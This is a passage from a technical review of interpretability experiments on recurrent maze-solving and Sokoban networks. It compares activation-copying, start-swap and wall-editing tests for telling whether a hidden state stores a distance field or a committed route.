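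The timing of the noise determines what a donor test can show. If noise is added only at the start and the experimenter later copies the entire hidden state into a recipient with the same maze, the recipient must do exactly what the donor did, even if the state contains nothing yet but the initial noise. If noise is added at every iteration, the recipient can continue from the copied state with fresh noise of its own. Assuming the network has no overall preference, the recipient then takes the donor's branch about half the time if the state does not yet contain a choice, and nearly always if it does. Copying at different iterations then shows when the choice forms.

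The recipient should run for several iterations after the copy, because noise can make a distance field look like a choice. For example, network A, whose hidden state holds distances, might have 6.98 at (0,1) and 7.01 at (1,0) because of noise. Its output head picks the smaller number, so a recipient of this state goes right. After another sweep with fresh noise, both numbers are close to 7 again and either may be smaller, so the donor no longer determines the direction. A network that maintains its choice would still go right.

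### How the loop repairs an edit

Recurrent networks can also repair deliberate edits. In the first section, raising the distance at (0,1) in network A from 7 to 9 sent the agent down, but only because the output head acted at once. One more sweep would have reset the cell to 1 + min(8, 6) = 7. Lowering the distance to 3 has a longer effect, because the neighbouring cells use the false value to update their own distances before the sweep corrects it. The whole field is correct again after four sweeps. The agent depends entirely on the distances in both cases, but an experimenter who waited too long would see no effect.

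Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that some trained maze solvers can recover after their hidden state is overwritten. Some of their networks receive the picture of the maze at every iteration, and others see it only at the beginning. After 50 iterations, the researchers replaced each network's activations with those from a different maze. After the swap, the networks that saw the picture only once solved none of the mazes. The best networks that saw it at every iteration solved all of them, in 28.8 iterations on average, compared with 22.1 in a normal run. The swap seems to have slowed these networks down but not changed their final answers.

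A donor state from the same maze may persist better, because the other shortest route is also a correct answer and nothing in the picture conflicts with it. But some networks end in the same state wherever they begin. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls this path independence, where "path" means the sequence of activations, not a route through the maze. Its simplest example is the rule h → (h + 1)/2, which leads to 1 from any starting value. Each iteration halves the distance to 1, so ten iterations shrink an edit by a factor of 1,024. The rule h → h + 1 preserves an edit of any size indefinitely.

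To measure the property, Anil and colleagues run a network on two inputs until its activations settle. They then rerun it on each input, starting from the state it reached on the other. The score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new end states, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. Networks with high scores tended to do better on problems harder than those in training.

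If the end state depends only on the maze, random starts lead to a single route, so the donor test has no donor. The paired-block test remains useful because the network may still be committed to that route. Anil and colleagues measured path independence on mazes without loops, so their scores don't cover ties. Even a high score on looped mazes would not rule out a second route, because the two end states might differ in only a few of their many numbers.

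Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net's activations do not always settle, and sometimes alternate between two points or two closed loops even when the network has solved the maze correctly. Donor and recipient should therefore come from the same iteration, and preferably from the same phase of the cycle. In the paired-block test, two runs in opposite phases could have very different activations even if their routes were the same. Averaging each run's activations over a full cycle reduces this risk.

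### Freezing, editing once and holding the edit

An experimenter can freeze the network so that the output head acts on the edited state without further iterations. This suits the start-swap test because the network cannot find a new route for the displaced agent, but it also makes the result depend on when the network is frozen. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* shows how much a few iterations can matter.

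Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a maze solver released by Bansal and colleagues on 32 small mazes. Without intervention, the network solved all 32. It solved none when they fixed each pixel's activations from the iteration at which its output last changed, while the other pixels went on computing. When they waited two more iterations before fixing each pixel, it solved 28, and when they waited four, it solved all 32. It also solved all 32 when they stored the outputs outside the network and left its activations alone. A pixel's answer can therefore be readable before its activations are ready for the rest of the network to use. Fixing all pixels together at iteration 30 did not reduce the number of small mazes solved, but on larger mazes, where the network was still computing, it reduced the number from 19 to zero.

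The alternative is to edit once and let the network continue, which shows whether later computation uses the change. Zhou and colleagues did this in looped models that follow a table giving the next state and an output symbol for each state and input symbol. The model reads the table and a series of 32 symbols, and its answer at position k first becomes correct on the kth pass through the loop. Zhou and colleagues paired inputs that had the same table and later symbols but different opening symbols. On the eighth pass, they copied the activations at position 8 from one run to the other. In each of ten models, the copy should have changed the remaining answers for 237 pairs. For every one of these pairs, all 24 remaining answers matched those of the run that supplied the activations.

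These copies resemble same-maze donors, since the two runs share everything after the edit and a simulator supplies the answers the copied state should produce. They also show how a late edit can mislead. In six models trained to have every answer right at the end, Zhou and colleagues copied the activations at position 16. Copying them on the sixteenth pass made the next answer follow the donor in 94.6 per cent of pairs. Inserting the same activations four passes later never did. When they also reset the next position to its own activations from the sixteenth pass, the next answer again followed the donor in 94.6 per cent of pairs. With the reset alone, the figure was 26.2 per cent.

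The downstream position's state had evidently changed, so it no longer responded to the copied activations as it would have earlier. In a maze, replacing the activations only around the start might also fail if the rest of the route was already in place. A null result from a late, partial edit is therefore weak evidence that the network has not committed to an outcome. Copying the whole state avoids the mismatch between early and late parts, but the copied state then determines the outcome unless fresh noise follows.

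An experimenter can also hold the edit by writing it back after every iteration. The loop then can't undo it, but the network may settle into a state it would never reach without the edit. If the experimenter holds network A's distance for (0,1) at 9, the agent goes down no matter how many sweeps follow, because the distance for (1,0) is still 7. The agent changes branches even though its hidden state contained no choice before the edit. Holding a changed distance can therefore show that distances guide the moves, but not that the network normally commits to a route.

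Holding is more useful when the experimenter edits one part of the state and looks for effects elsewhere. In a network that draws complete paths, the experimenter could hold the donor's activations at (0,1) and (1,0), the two cells next to the start, and check whether the drawn path now includes (4,2). If it does, the rest of the network has adjusted to the change. The experimenter could also disable the process that makes the choice, as in winner-take-all ablations of Sokoban networks.

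### Tests that change the field and the route together

Many well-known interventions can't separate a field from a route. When the donor comes from a different maze, its walls, distances and route all differ from the recipient's, so any of them could cause a change in behaviour. The same question arises whenever researchers patch donor activations into HRM. If a network recovers, as Bansal and colleagues' networks did, the recovery shows that it re-reads the maze but not what it had stored.

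Moving the goal has the same drawback, whether the experimenter moves it in the picture or in the hidden state. If the goal in the ring moves from (4,4) to (4,0), the distance at (1,0) becomes 3 and the distance at (0,1) becomes 5. The agent then goes down whether the network recomputes a field, a direction map, a route set or a committed route.

Bansal and colleagues also moved the goal two steps closer to the start after their networks had solved the maze, and the networks that re-read the picture corrected their solutions within a few iterations. In a maze without loops, this change removes two cells from the route. In a distance field, it lowers the distances on the start's side of the new goal by two but leaves the direction of descent there unchanged. Fast correction is therefore compatible with a hidden state that holds either a distance field or a route.

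*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment of this type, which altered an agent's internal representation of its goal. The goal was a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner of the maze during training. The network has fifteen convolutional layers and, about halfway through, 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. In eleven of these channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the eleven to a large positive value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

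They also replaced all eleven channels with activations from other mazes. At squares where the route to the cheese diverges from the route to the top right corner, the agent's most likely move changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the donor maze, and in 11 per cent if it was in the same place. This is good evidence that the channels influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing the channels did, so the network also had other sources of information about the cheese's position.

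None of this is evidence about how the agent gets to its goal. The mazes have no loops, so there is never a second route to choose. The network is also feed-forward. It computes every move from the current picture and carries no hidden state between moves, so it could work out a route on each pass but couldn't remember one. Mini and colleagues set out to find goals, and their interventions suited that purpose.

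### Signs that an edit has failed

In training, the agent reached a cell only by moving there, so the start-swap test may put the network in a situation it never encountered. Wrong moves from off-route cells could then result from the edit disrupting the network rather than from the lack of a field. To check for this, the experimenter can also move the agent forward along its own route, for example to (0,2) on the ring. A field, a direction map and a committed route that the agent consults by position all give the right move there. If the agent fails at (0,2) as often as at (2,0), or walks into walls at both, the test provides little evidence about what the hidden state contains.

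Donor states from the same maze are less likely to be unfamiliar to the network, provided they are copied whole, because the network reached them itself in that maze. A state that combines halves from two runs may contain two broken routes. The maze itself can also be unfamiliar, with or without an edit, as when a network trained only on trees is given a maze with a ring.

Other edits succeed only because they force the output. If the experimenter overwrites the activations that feed the output head, the agent makes the corresponding move whatever else the state contains. Typically, the effect appears when the edit comes just before the output but disappears if the network runs for more steps. In a network that draws the whole path, the output may change only in the edited cells, leaving gaps or parts of both routes. For an agent that moves step by step, the experimenter can test for this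 by editing the state at the start of the corridor in the T maze and checking the turn four moves later. The moves in between are the same for both routes, so forcing only the next move does not affect the turn.

When two routes are tied, almost any disturbance might tip the agent from one to the other, so a change of branch means little without a comparison. One control shifts the recipient's hidden state by the same amount as the donor's state would, but in a random direction. This control is rather lenient, because a random direction in a hidden state of 800 numbers typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.035 with any particular direction the network uses. A stricter control uses a donor that took the same branch as the recipient, since its state differs in ways that occur naturally. Copying a state back into its own run should change nothing, and it had no effect in the experiments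 of Zhou and colleagues.

Mini and colleagues included a control of this sort by replacing eleven randomly chosen channels. Averaged over all free squares, this changed the agent's move probabilities by 0.54 per cent when the donor's cheese was at a random location and by 0.60 per cent when it was in the same place. Replacing the cheese channels changed them by 1.26 and 0.88 per cent. Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the location differed. However, they also had a larger effect than the random channels when the location was the same, so part of their influence was unrelated to the cheese's position.

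Suppose that in a donor test, donors from the other branch redirect the agent in 90 of 100 pairs, donors from the same branch in 5, and random changes in 8. A stored choice would explain these results well. If the numbers were 50, 45 and 48, the edits would show only that the tie is easily broken.

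## Checking the tests on networks whose contents are known

Donors that redirect the agent in 90 of 100 pairs are strong evidence of a stored choice only if the donor test distinguishes networks that store choices from those that don't. To check this, an experimenter needs networks built with known contents. If a network built to hold a value map fails the start-swap test, either the edit or the reasoning behind the test is flawed, and the same failure in a trained network would mean little.

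Researchers have built some networks around a value map, others around a distance field that the network then turns into a route, and others around a single route. Nobody appears to have run the start-swap test or the same-maze donor test on any of them, so for now we can only predict the results from the designs.

### A built-in value map

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, put a planning algorithm inside a neural network. Value iteration, the standard way to compute a value map, sweeps over the cells and sets each value to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The network does this with ordinary convolutions:

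1. A few convolutional layers turn the picture of the maze into a reward map R, with one number per cell. The value map V starts at zero.
2. For each action a, a convolution takes a weighted sum of the rewards and values in a small window around each cell c. The result, Q_a(c), estimates how good action a is in that cell.
3. The new value of the cell is the highest of these numbers, V(c) = max Q_a(c), taken over the actions.
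4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat a fixed number of times with the same weights.
5. The network reads off Q_a at the agent's cell for every action, and a final layer turns these numbers into a move.

For the ring, one can choose the weights by hand. Let R be 1 at the goal, −10 in the walls and 0 elsewhere, and let

Q_a(c) = R(c) + 0.9 V(the cell that action a leads to).

After one sweep only the goal has a positive value, and after nine the start does too. The episode does not end at the goal, so an agent could step off it and return for another reward. The goal's value therefore rises towards 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, and the value of every other free cell approaches 5.26 × 0.9^d, where d is its distance in steps from the goal. The start reaches 2.27 and both of its neighbours reach 2.52.

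In the grid-world version, the picture shows the walls and the goal, and the agent's position enters only in step 5, so the repeated part cannot contain a committed route. In the start-swap test, the agent should make the right move from (2,0), or from any other free cell, without another sweep. In the donor test, the copy should have no effect, because both runs have the same value map. Together, these outcomes correctly indicate a distance field or value map.

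With too few sweeps, this test would give the wrong result. After six sweeps, the hand-set network has positive values only up to five steps from the goal. At (1,0), seven steps away, both neighbours still have the value 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing its next move. An experimenter who tested only that cell would conclude that the network had no value map, although a value map is all it contains. Testing cells at several distances would show how far the map extends.

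Training makes the contents less certain than setting the weights by hand. The network learns its own reward map and convolution weights, and many sets of numbers other than true values would produce the same moves. Two later designs changed the repeated step in opposite directions. Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018), in *Value Propagation Networks*, gave each cell its own number p(c), which controls how much value passes into it. A wall can then simply have a p near 0. In one version V starts as a copy of R, and each sweep applies

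V(c) ← max[V(c), R(c) + p(c) · (V(n) − R(c))],

taken over the neighbours n. With R = 1 at the goal, R = 0 elsewhere and p = 0.9 in free cells, this gives exactly 0.9^d.

Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, found that value iteration networks were unstable in training and replaced the maximum with a gated update, which learns how much of the old state to keep. The resulting network stores a list of numbers for each cell, none of which has to be a value. It may well plan better, but it is a poor control for the tests because its architecture no longer determines what it stores.

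### A field followed by a route

Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000 × Faster than Looped Models*, extended the learned energy function that fills dead ends in tree mazes to handle mazes with loops. The original version solved none of the Maze-Hard test mazes, because which side of a loop to keep depends on distances to the goal and the network had nowhere to store them. The extension adds a hidden layer with one number z(c) for each open cell. The network solves a maze in two relaxations. The hidden layer settles first, and then the answer settles.

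In the first relaxation, every cell repeatedly takes the sum of its neighbours' numbers divided by m:

z(c) ← (1/m) · Σ z(n), with an extra 1 added to the sum at the goal.

The network learns m, but the design keeps it above 4, the largest possible number of neighbours. Each update then shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least m/4, so the layer reaches the same final state from any starting state. If all cells start at zero, a cell at distance d from the goal first becomes positive after d + 1 updates. The result depends only on the open cells and the goal.

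From these numbers, each cell gives each of its neighbours and itself a weight proportional to z and to a learned preference for that direction. Drawing a pointer from each cell to the cell it weights most produces a tree rooted at the goal, which is effectively a direction map. The second relaxation starts with every open cell marked as part of the path and keeps the start and the goal on. Cells joined by a pointer support each other, while a cell that nothing points to switches off. The leaves of the tree disappear first, then the cells behind them, until only the branch from the start to the goal is left.

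The network, which has 29 learned parameters, reproduced the stored path in 999 of the 1,000 Maze-Hard test mazes in each of three training runs. Each run failed on the same maze, where a six-cell dead end beside the path stayed on because its cells supported one another. These are the researchers' own results, from a November 2026 preprint. Matching the stored path also required breaking ties the same way as the search that produced the labels. That search used a fixed order of neighbours, so the network's direction preferences could reproduce its choices.

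Hoover and colleagues built this distance field into the network, so the result is not evidence that training discovers distance fields. When they let the network learn an input for each type of cell, instead of supplying one at the goal, it solved none of the 300 development mazes across three runs.

The hidden layer is also only approximately a distance field. It adds up contributions from all walks to the goal, including those that double back, and a walk of k steps contributes m^−(k+1). A cell with many routes to the goal therefore gets a higher number than one at the same distance with a single route. Suppose one neighbour of a junction is six steps from the goal along a corridor, and another is eight steps away across an open 5 × 5 room with 70 shortest paths. With m = 5, the neighbour in the room gets the higher number, so the pointer takes the longer route unless the preference for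 the corridor's direction is strong enough. A larger m prevents this in the example. The high accuracy suggests that such cases are rare in Maze-Hard or that training finds values that handle them.

The expected result of the start-swap test depends on which part of the network the experimenter keeps. Suppose the network's preferences send the agent along the upper route of the ring. If the experimenter keeps only the hidden layer, moves the start to (2,0) and reruns the second relaxation from the beginning, the answer should be the correct path down and along the bottom. If the experimenter also freezes the finished answer, the cells next to (2,0) are off, so the network outputs no move. The test should therefore identify the hidden layer as a field and the answer as a committed route, and both identifications are correct.

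The donor test has no natural donor here, because the hidden layer has only one final state and the preferences always break a tie the same way. An experimenter could make one by swapping the preferences for right and down in a second copy of the network. But putting only the second copy's answer into the first would probably not redirect the agent reliably. The first copy maintains its choice through the pointers, and none of them points to (1,0), so the relaxation would tend to remove the new route from that end.

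The paired-block test suits this network better. A wall on the lower route and its mirror image on the upper route should change the hidden layer by the same amount, since the update treats all neighbours alike. In the finished answer, the lower wall should change only the cell it fills, while the upper wall should change the thirteen cells worked out earlier for a committed route. An experimenter who pooled the two layers would get an intermediate result and might miss that each layer is a clean example of a different kind of representation.

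### A front that starts at the goal

In *The Lagrangian Brain*, a preprint also from November 2026, He and Wu solve the same mazes without an answer layer. They propose that a brain represents every rule and goal by a multiplier, a variable that grows while a constraint is violated and pushes activity back towards satisfying it. In a maze, each cell has an "occupancy" multiplier that rises when the cell is active, limits how long it can stay active, and then leaks away.

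The computation begins by activating the goal. A silent cell becomes active when a neighbour is active and its own multiplier is low, and afterwards it can't fire again for a while. Activity therefore spreads outward as a front, one cell per step, and reaches each cell after a number of steps equal to its distance from the goal. When the front reaches the start, the multipliers near the goal have been leaking longest, so they are lowest there and rise with distance. A path that follows decreasing multipliers therefore reaches the goal by a shortest route.

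The ring shows how close this is to a value map. Suppose each multiplier jumps to 1 when the front arrives and then loses a tenth of its size at every step. When the front reaches the start, the multiplier there is 1, those next to it are 0.9, and the one at the goal is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The value map with γ = 0.9 has the same numbers in reverse order. One step later, every multiplier has shrunk by a tenth, but their order is unchanged. A probe that assigns a fixed value to each distance would do badly if the experimenter mixed recordings from different times, even though the network could still navigate.

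He and Wu report finding shortest paths in 100.0 per cent of the Maze-Hard test mazes, all matching the stored path. They fitted only the order of directions at ties and the decision to start the front at the goal. The same rule solved all their loop-free mazes with sides of 60, 120 and 240 cells. The network found no paths when it settled under a rule learned from 3 × 3 windows of training paths, without a front from the goal. The maze experiment supports this method of planning, but it offers little evidence for the theory's much broader claims about the brain, since flood-fill gives the same distances without multipliers.

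The front and the activity in Hoover and colleagues' hidden layer both spread from the goal and don't depend on the start, but the front's multipliers rise with distance from the goal while the hidden layer's values fall. In the energy model, the route forms inside the network during the second relaxation, whereas with the front, a separate rule traces the route afterwards from the multipliers.

The start-swap test should therefore succeed from any cell that the front has reached, as long as the multipliers have not leaked below the noise. The donor test should have no effect, because two runs stopped at the same moment contain the same multipliers and the fixed order of directions breaks the tie. Copying from a later moment should also leave the branch unchanged if the leak preserves the order of the multipliers. This would be a useful control because it would change nearly every number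 in the hidden state without changing what the agent does.

The theory also includes a second wave, which spreads from the agent's current position. Its product with the wave from the goal is meant to describe where the agent will go. On the ring, this product, like the sum of the distances from the start and the goal, can mark only the route set, not a committed route.

### A route in space and time

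Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, designed a network that does settle on one route. They call it a spacetime attractor. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network returns to after a small disturbance. They took inspiration from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where neurons in monkeys and mice represent the successive steps of a memorised sequence at the same time.

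The network has a separate neuron for every combination of a place and a delay. One neuron fires if the agent is to be at (0,2) in two steps, and a different one fires if it is to be there in three. Neurons for neighbouring places at successive delays excite each other, so the connections contain a map of the maze. Neurons for different places at the same delay compete. The neurons with delay zero receive the agent's position as input, and the others receive the expected rewards. When the goal is fixed, the reward input is the same at each delay.

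Once the network has settled, a neuron's activity is proportional to the product of three quantities: one that grows with the reward at its place and time, the total activity of neighbouring places one step earlier, and the total activity of neighbouring places one step later. A place is therefore active only if the agent can get there in time and continue from there. The agent moves to the reachable place that is most active at delay one. The plan then shifts forward by a step, so the network holds a route timed from the present moment.

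The multiplication also breaks ties. Suppose both routes round the ring are active, and at each delay in the middle the upper place has activity 0.6 and the lower one 0.4. Multiplying the activities one step earlier and one step later gives 0.36 for the upper place and 0.16 for the lower, which normalise to 0.69 and 0.31. If the lead is the same at the neighbouring delays, another full update raises 0.69 to 0.84, and the one after that raises it to 0.96. The real network changes more gradually, but a small random lead grows in the same way until one route wins.

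Jensen and colleagues tested this on a small maze with two separate, equally good paths. They ran the network 1,000 times with noise, each time starting with all places equally active. It settled on both paths across the runs, neither much more often than the other. In another maze, where one path was shorter, the network reliably settled on the shorter one. But when they started it with activity at a single place on the longer path, two steps into the future, it settled on the longer path.

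The network is an unusually good positive control because it stays on the longer path, even though this is an error for a shortest-path solver. An agent that keeps to a plan when a better one is available shows the strict commitment that Bratman and colleagues described. The energy model can't do this with its hidden layer, because that layer doesn't retain its starting state.

The experiment is also close to a donor test. Activity at one place was enough to select a whole path, even a worse one, so copying in all the activity from a run that took the other of two equal paths should certainly redirect the agent in the hand-built network, though this remains a prediction. Copying at different moments during settling, with fresh noise afterwards, would also check whether the donor test can show when a decision was made.

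For the start-swap test, suppose the network has settled on the upper route of the ring and the experimenter moves the agent to (2,0). If the activity is frozen, the only strongly active place at delay one is (0,1), which the agent can't reach. The two cells next to the agent are almost silent, so its move should be no better than a guess. If the network keeps running with the new position as input, it will probably find a new plan. Jensen and colleagues allow 400 iterations between moves, so this replanning could easily be mistaken for a stored field.

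The paired-block test needs an adjustment for the hand-built network, which receives no picture of the walls because the maze is in its connections. The experimenter has to add a wall by changing those connections, then compare the network's activity before and after the change.

### What the comparison with value-based agents shows

Jensen and colleagues compared the spacetime attractor with two standard models from neuroscience. A temporal-difference agent learns a value for every place by repeatedly adjusting it towards the reward received plus the value of the next place. A successor-representation agent stores the expected discounted number of visits to each place from every other place, and computes values by multiplying these expected visits by the current rewards. In this comparison, the expected visits were based on random movement through the maze, so the values sum contributions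 from all walks, much like the hidden layer in the energy model.

The tests used 4 × 4 mazes and trials of up to six moves, and the main measure was how often an agent chose the best first move. All three agents handled a goal that stayed in the same place across trials. When the goal changed between trials, the temporal-difference agent failed because it had learned values for old goals, while the other two succeeded. When the goal moved during a trial, only the spacetime attractor reliably planned to intercept it. The successor-representation agent averaged the rewards over the trial, which discarded information about when the goal would be in each place. The attractor's advantage grew when every place had a random reward at every moment.

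However, these results don't show that storing a route is better than storing a field. A value map with one number for every place and time could also guide an agent to a moving goal, and such a map is still a field. The agent that stored a route was also the only one that kept track of time, so the comparison varied two things at once. With a single fixed goal, as in most maze benchmarks, all three agents could succeed, so an experimenter could not tell from performance which one they were testing.

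Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the other agents could have a separate state for each place and time, but they object to how large this would make the successor representation's table. With 16 places and six time steps, there would be 96 states, so the table would need 96 × 96, or 9,216, entries. The attractor needs only 96 neurons, but the two numbers are not quite comparable because the second leaves out the connections between neurons. Those connections need a 16 × 16 table for each pair of successive delays, though the total is still well below 9,216.

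### Networks that learned to store the future

Training can produce something similar to the hand-built design. Jensen and colleagues trained five recurrent networks, each with 800 hidden units, on mazes where every place had a random reward between −1 and 1 at each time step. Each network saw all the rewards during a planning period, then had to make six moves without seeing them again. Training taught the networks only to choose the best next action and penalised large weights and high activity, so nothing directly required them to represent the distant future.

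Linear probes could predict from the hidden state where the agent would be at each later step. Jensen and colleagues tested each probe on trials in which the agent was at a position left out of the probe's training data. This is a stronger test than the one Simmons-Edler and colleagues ran in their arena, because a probe can't succeed by learning which places usually follow the current one. A probe trained at step 1 to predict the agent's location at step 3 also predicted its location two steps ahead at other times, as expected if the plan shifts forward with each move.

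The researchers then compared the strengths of the connections between the parts of the hidden state that represented successive steps with the map of which places were adjacent in the maze. The correlation was 0.91 (standard deviation 0.07). The correlation with the maps of other mazes was 0.72, presumably because mazes on the same grid share many pairs of adjacent places. The difference of 0.19 is therefore a better measure than the 0.91 of what the networks had learned about their own maze.

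For the intervention, Jensen and colleagues used a maze with a better path, worth 1.0 at each place, and a worse one, worth 0.7. After a network had settled on the better path, they pushed its hidden state towards a single place on the worse one. A weak push had little effect, but a strong one switched the representation to the whole of the worse path, including places they hadn't pushed it towards. The parts of the plan are therefore linked, which is difficult to explain if the hidden state contains only separate predictions for each step.

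When the push ended, the trained networks returned to the better path, whereas the hand-built attractor could stay on the worse one. A trained network evidently had only one stable plan in this maze. That is sensible when one path is better, but it doesn't show what happens when two paths are equally good. The network might stay on whichever path it is pushed to, or it might always return to the same one because of a slight bias in its weights. A donor test would be useful only in the first case, where a copied state should redirect the agent for the rest of the trial. Nobody has reported running that test.

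The start-swap test could be especially informative in these networks because they receive no reward information while the agent moves. After an experimenter moves the agent off its route partway through its moves, the network can't work out a new plan from its inputs alone. If its hidden state contains only the planned places, the next move should be poor. If the moves are consistently good, the hidden state must also contain rewards or values for places outside the plan.

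Navigation networks do not all represent the same things. Networks that Jensen and colleagues trained on fixed or moving goals did not reliably learn a timed plan, and those that did not still carried information about which places they would visit at some point. Penalties on activity and weights favoured these simpler solutions. The networks trained on random rewards needed about 300 hidden units before they represented the future clearly and performed well. An untimed route or a field is therefore at least as plausible as a spacetime attractor in a network that solves ordinary mazes.

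Another set of networks received the walls as input, with a new maze in every trial, and performed nearly as well as those trained on a single maze. They represented planned moves from one place to another, and a wall suppressed the moves it blocked. Because the weights stayed the same in all mazes, an experimenter could run the paired-block test on these networks by changing only the input.

### The reviewers' objections

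In eLife's public reviews of an earlier version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, one reviewer questioned whether the network was really an attractor, since the trained networks ran for few time steps compared with how slowly their neurons changed. The other pointed out that nobody had shown whether a path persists without continuous input. A network that can hold a plan only while it receives the rewards as input would be closer to computing the plan continuously than to storing it in memory.

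The journal's page has no point-by-point reply, but the published article has evidence on this question. Jensen and colleagues removed the reward input from the hand-built network after it had settled on one of two paths, and diffuse activity around the agent replaced the plan. They state that the network's stable patterns depend on continuing input, unlike those of classic attractor models. The trained networks differ because they had to maintain their plans through six moves without the rewards.

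The first reviewer also suspected that the reward inputs already did most of the planning. This objection is weak when the goal is fixed, because the input is the same for every delay and doesn't indicate a path. It is stronger when goals move or rewards are random, because someone has to work out in advance which locations will be rewarding and when. Jensen and colleagues assume that this information is available and don't specify where it comes from.

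The second reviewer argued that much of the difference between the attractor and the other agents came from giving the attractor a state for every place and time, not from a new way of planning. The review quotes the earlier version as calling the difference a property of the state space "rather than the decision making algorithm". In the published article, the phrase is "as well as the decision making algorithm". The comparison can't support this stronger claim for the algorithm because it still has no agent that stores values for every place and time.

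The same reviewer asked whether any network trained on trials of fixed length might develop a representation of future time steps. Most of the networks trained on simpler goals did not, even though their trials were also limited to six moves, and this partly answers the question. Random rewards, rather than trial length alone, made a timed plan worth storing. The scale of these experiments is a more serious limitation for the tests. In mazes of 10 × 10 places, the hand-built network reliably planned 15 moves and sometimes 30, but only without noise and when given the earliest time it could reach the goal. When it failed to plan over longer distances, its plan usually jumped straight from the start to the goal. A probe could perfectly decode the place at each time step of such a plan, even though the places would not form a route.

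## Sokoban networks: activations read both as a value function and as a route

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent moves one square at a time and can push a box only if the square beyond it is free. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. Levels in Boxoban, the collection researchers usually train on, have an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets.

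A Sokoban level is like a maze for a single box. The box's square is the start, a target is the goal, and the distance field gives the number of pushes from each square to the target. Direction maps, route sets and committed routes also have counterparts in Sokoban. The analogy is imperfect because the agent has to walk around the box before pushing it in a new direction, and boxes can block each other.

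In 2019, a team led by Arthur Guez introduced a Sokoban-playing network called the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its old state it keeps and how much new information it adds. In the convolutional version, each square of the board has its own list of numbers, which the network updates from the 3 × 3 patch around that square, using the same weights everywhere. The most studied variant stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times, called ticks, before each move, so every move follows nine layers of computation. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, and the hidden state carries over from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, each with one number per square, for a total of 96 channels.

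The network learns by reinforcement learning alone, without a model of the game or examples of plans. Its rewards include 10 for solving the level, 1 for putting a box on a target and −0.1 for every step. Nobody chose what its hidden state should contain, unlike in the hand-built networks of the previous section.

### Decoding future pushes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for two kinds of information at each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each label is one of four directions, or NEVER if the event doesn't happen in the rest of the episode. The labels come from what the agent goes on to do, not from a solver.

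Bush and colleagues used linear probes that took as input only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer, so each probe had 160 weights, 32 for each of the five labels. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Most squares are labelled NEVER, so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting that label. They therefore scored the probes by macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms for each label and gives all five labels equal weight.

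The probes trained on the hidden state did far better than the same probes trained on the raw picture of the level. Widening the input to a 3 × 3 patch helped the picture-based probes a great deal but hardly helped the hidden-state probes, so most of the information was already in the hidden state at the square. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) probed all three layers of a separate network at once and obtained F1 scores of 86.4 for box directions and 72.3 for agent directions on hard levels.

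The NEVER label helps distinguish a route from a direction map. A linear probe that reads one square can't follow a direction map's arrows from square to square, so its success at separating NEVER from the four directions is evidence that the hidden state marks a route, or at least a set of routes. But these labels can't be used to tell whether the network also represents a correct direction for squares that no box will cross, because training would teach the probe to ignore that direction and output NEVER.

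Bush and colleagues also drew the decoded box routes tick by tick. In their examples, pieces of route grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they meet. Some early routes are impossible, such as one through a corridor where the agent could not get behind the box. Longer routes replace these a few ticks later. In other examples, two boxes first have routes to the same target, and then one box's route changes to lead to a different target.

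When the agent had to stand still for its first five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over the 15 extra ticks. Waiting also helped it solve levels in which the obvious first push closes off a corridor with another box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting moves to do so when it was fourteen squares long. Something evidently has to travel the length of the corridor before the agent can avoid the mistake. This could be either a growing route or a spreading distance field, since both would take longer in a longer corridor.

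Changing the walls mid-episode gives clearer evidence. When Bush and colleagues blocked a planned box route, the network found another over the next few moves. They also removed a wall to open a shorter route. The decoded route switched to the shortcut in three of five examples and stayed on the longer route in the other two. They suggest that the network may represent some routes as complete and stop searching.

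This is close to the test of strict commitment that Bratman and colleagues' theory suggests, in which a better option appears and the agent doesn't reconsider. A distance field should have adapted in all five levels. In the two where the network didn't adapt, the drawings show at least three more moves, or nine ticks, which is enough for 27 sweeps if each layer performs one per tick. The wall disappeared after the second or third move in those two levels, and after the first move in two of the three where the network adapted. We would expect this pattern if the network became less likely to change its route over time, but five hand-made levels are too few to establish that.

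### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the network uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same place. In one set the agent chooses a route for itself, and in the other it chooses a route for a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for NEVER to the hidden state at squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, and compared the probes' vectors with random ones of similar size.

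| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
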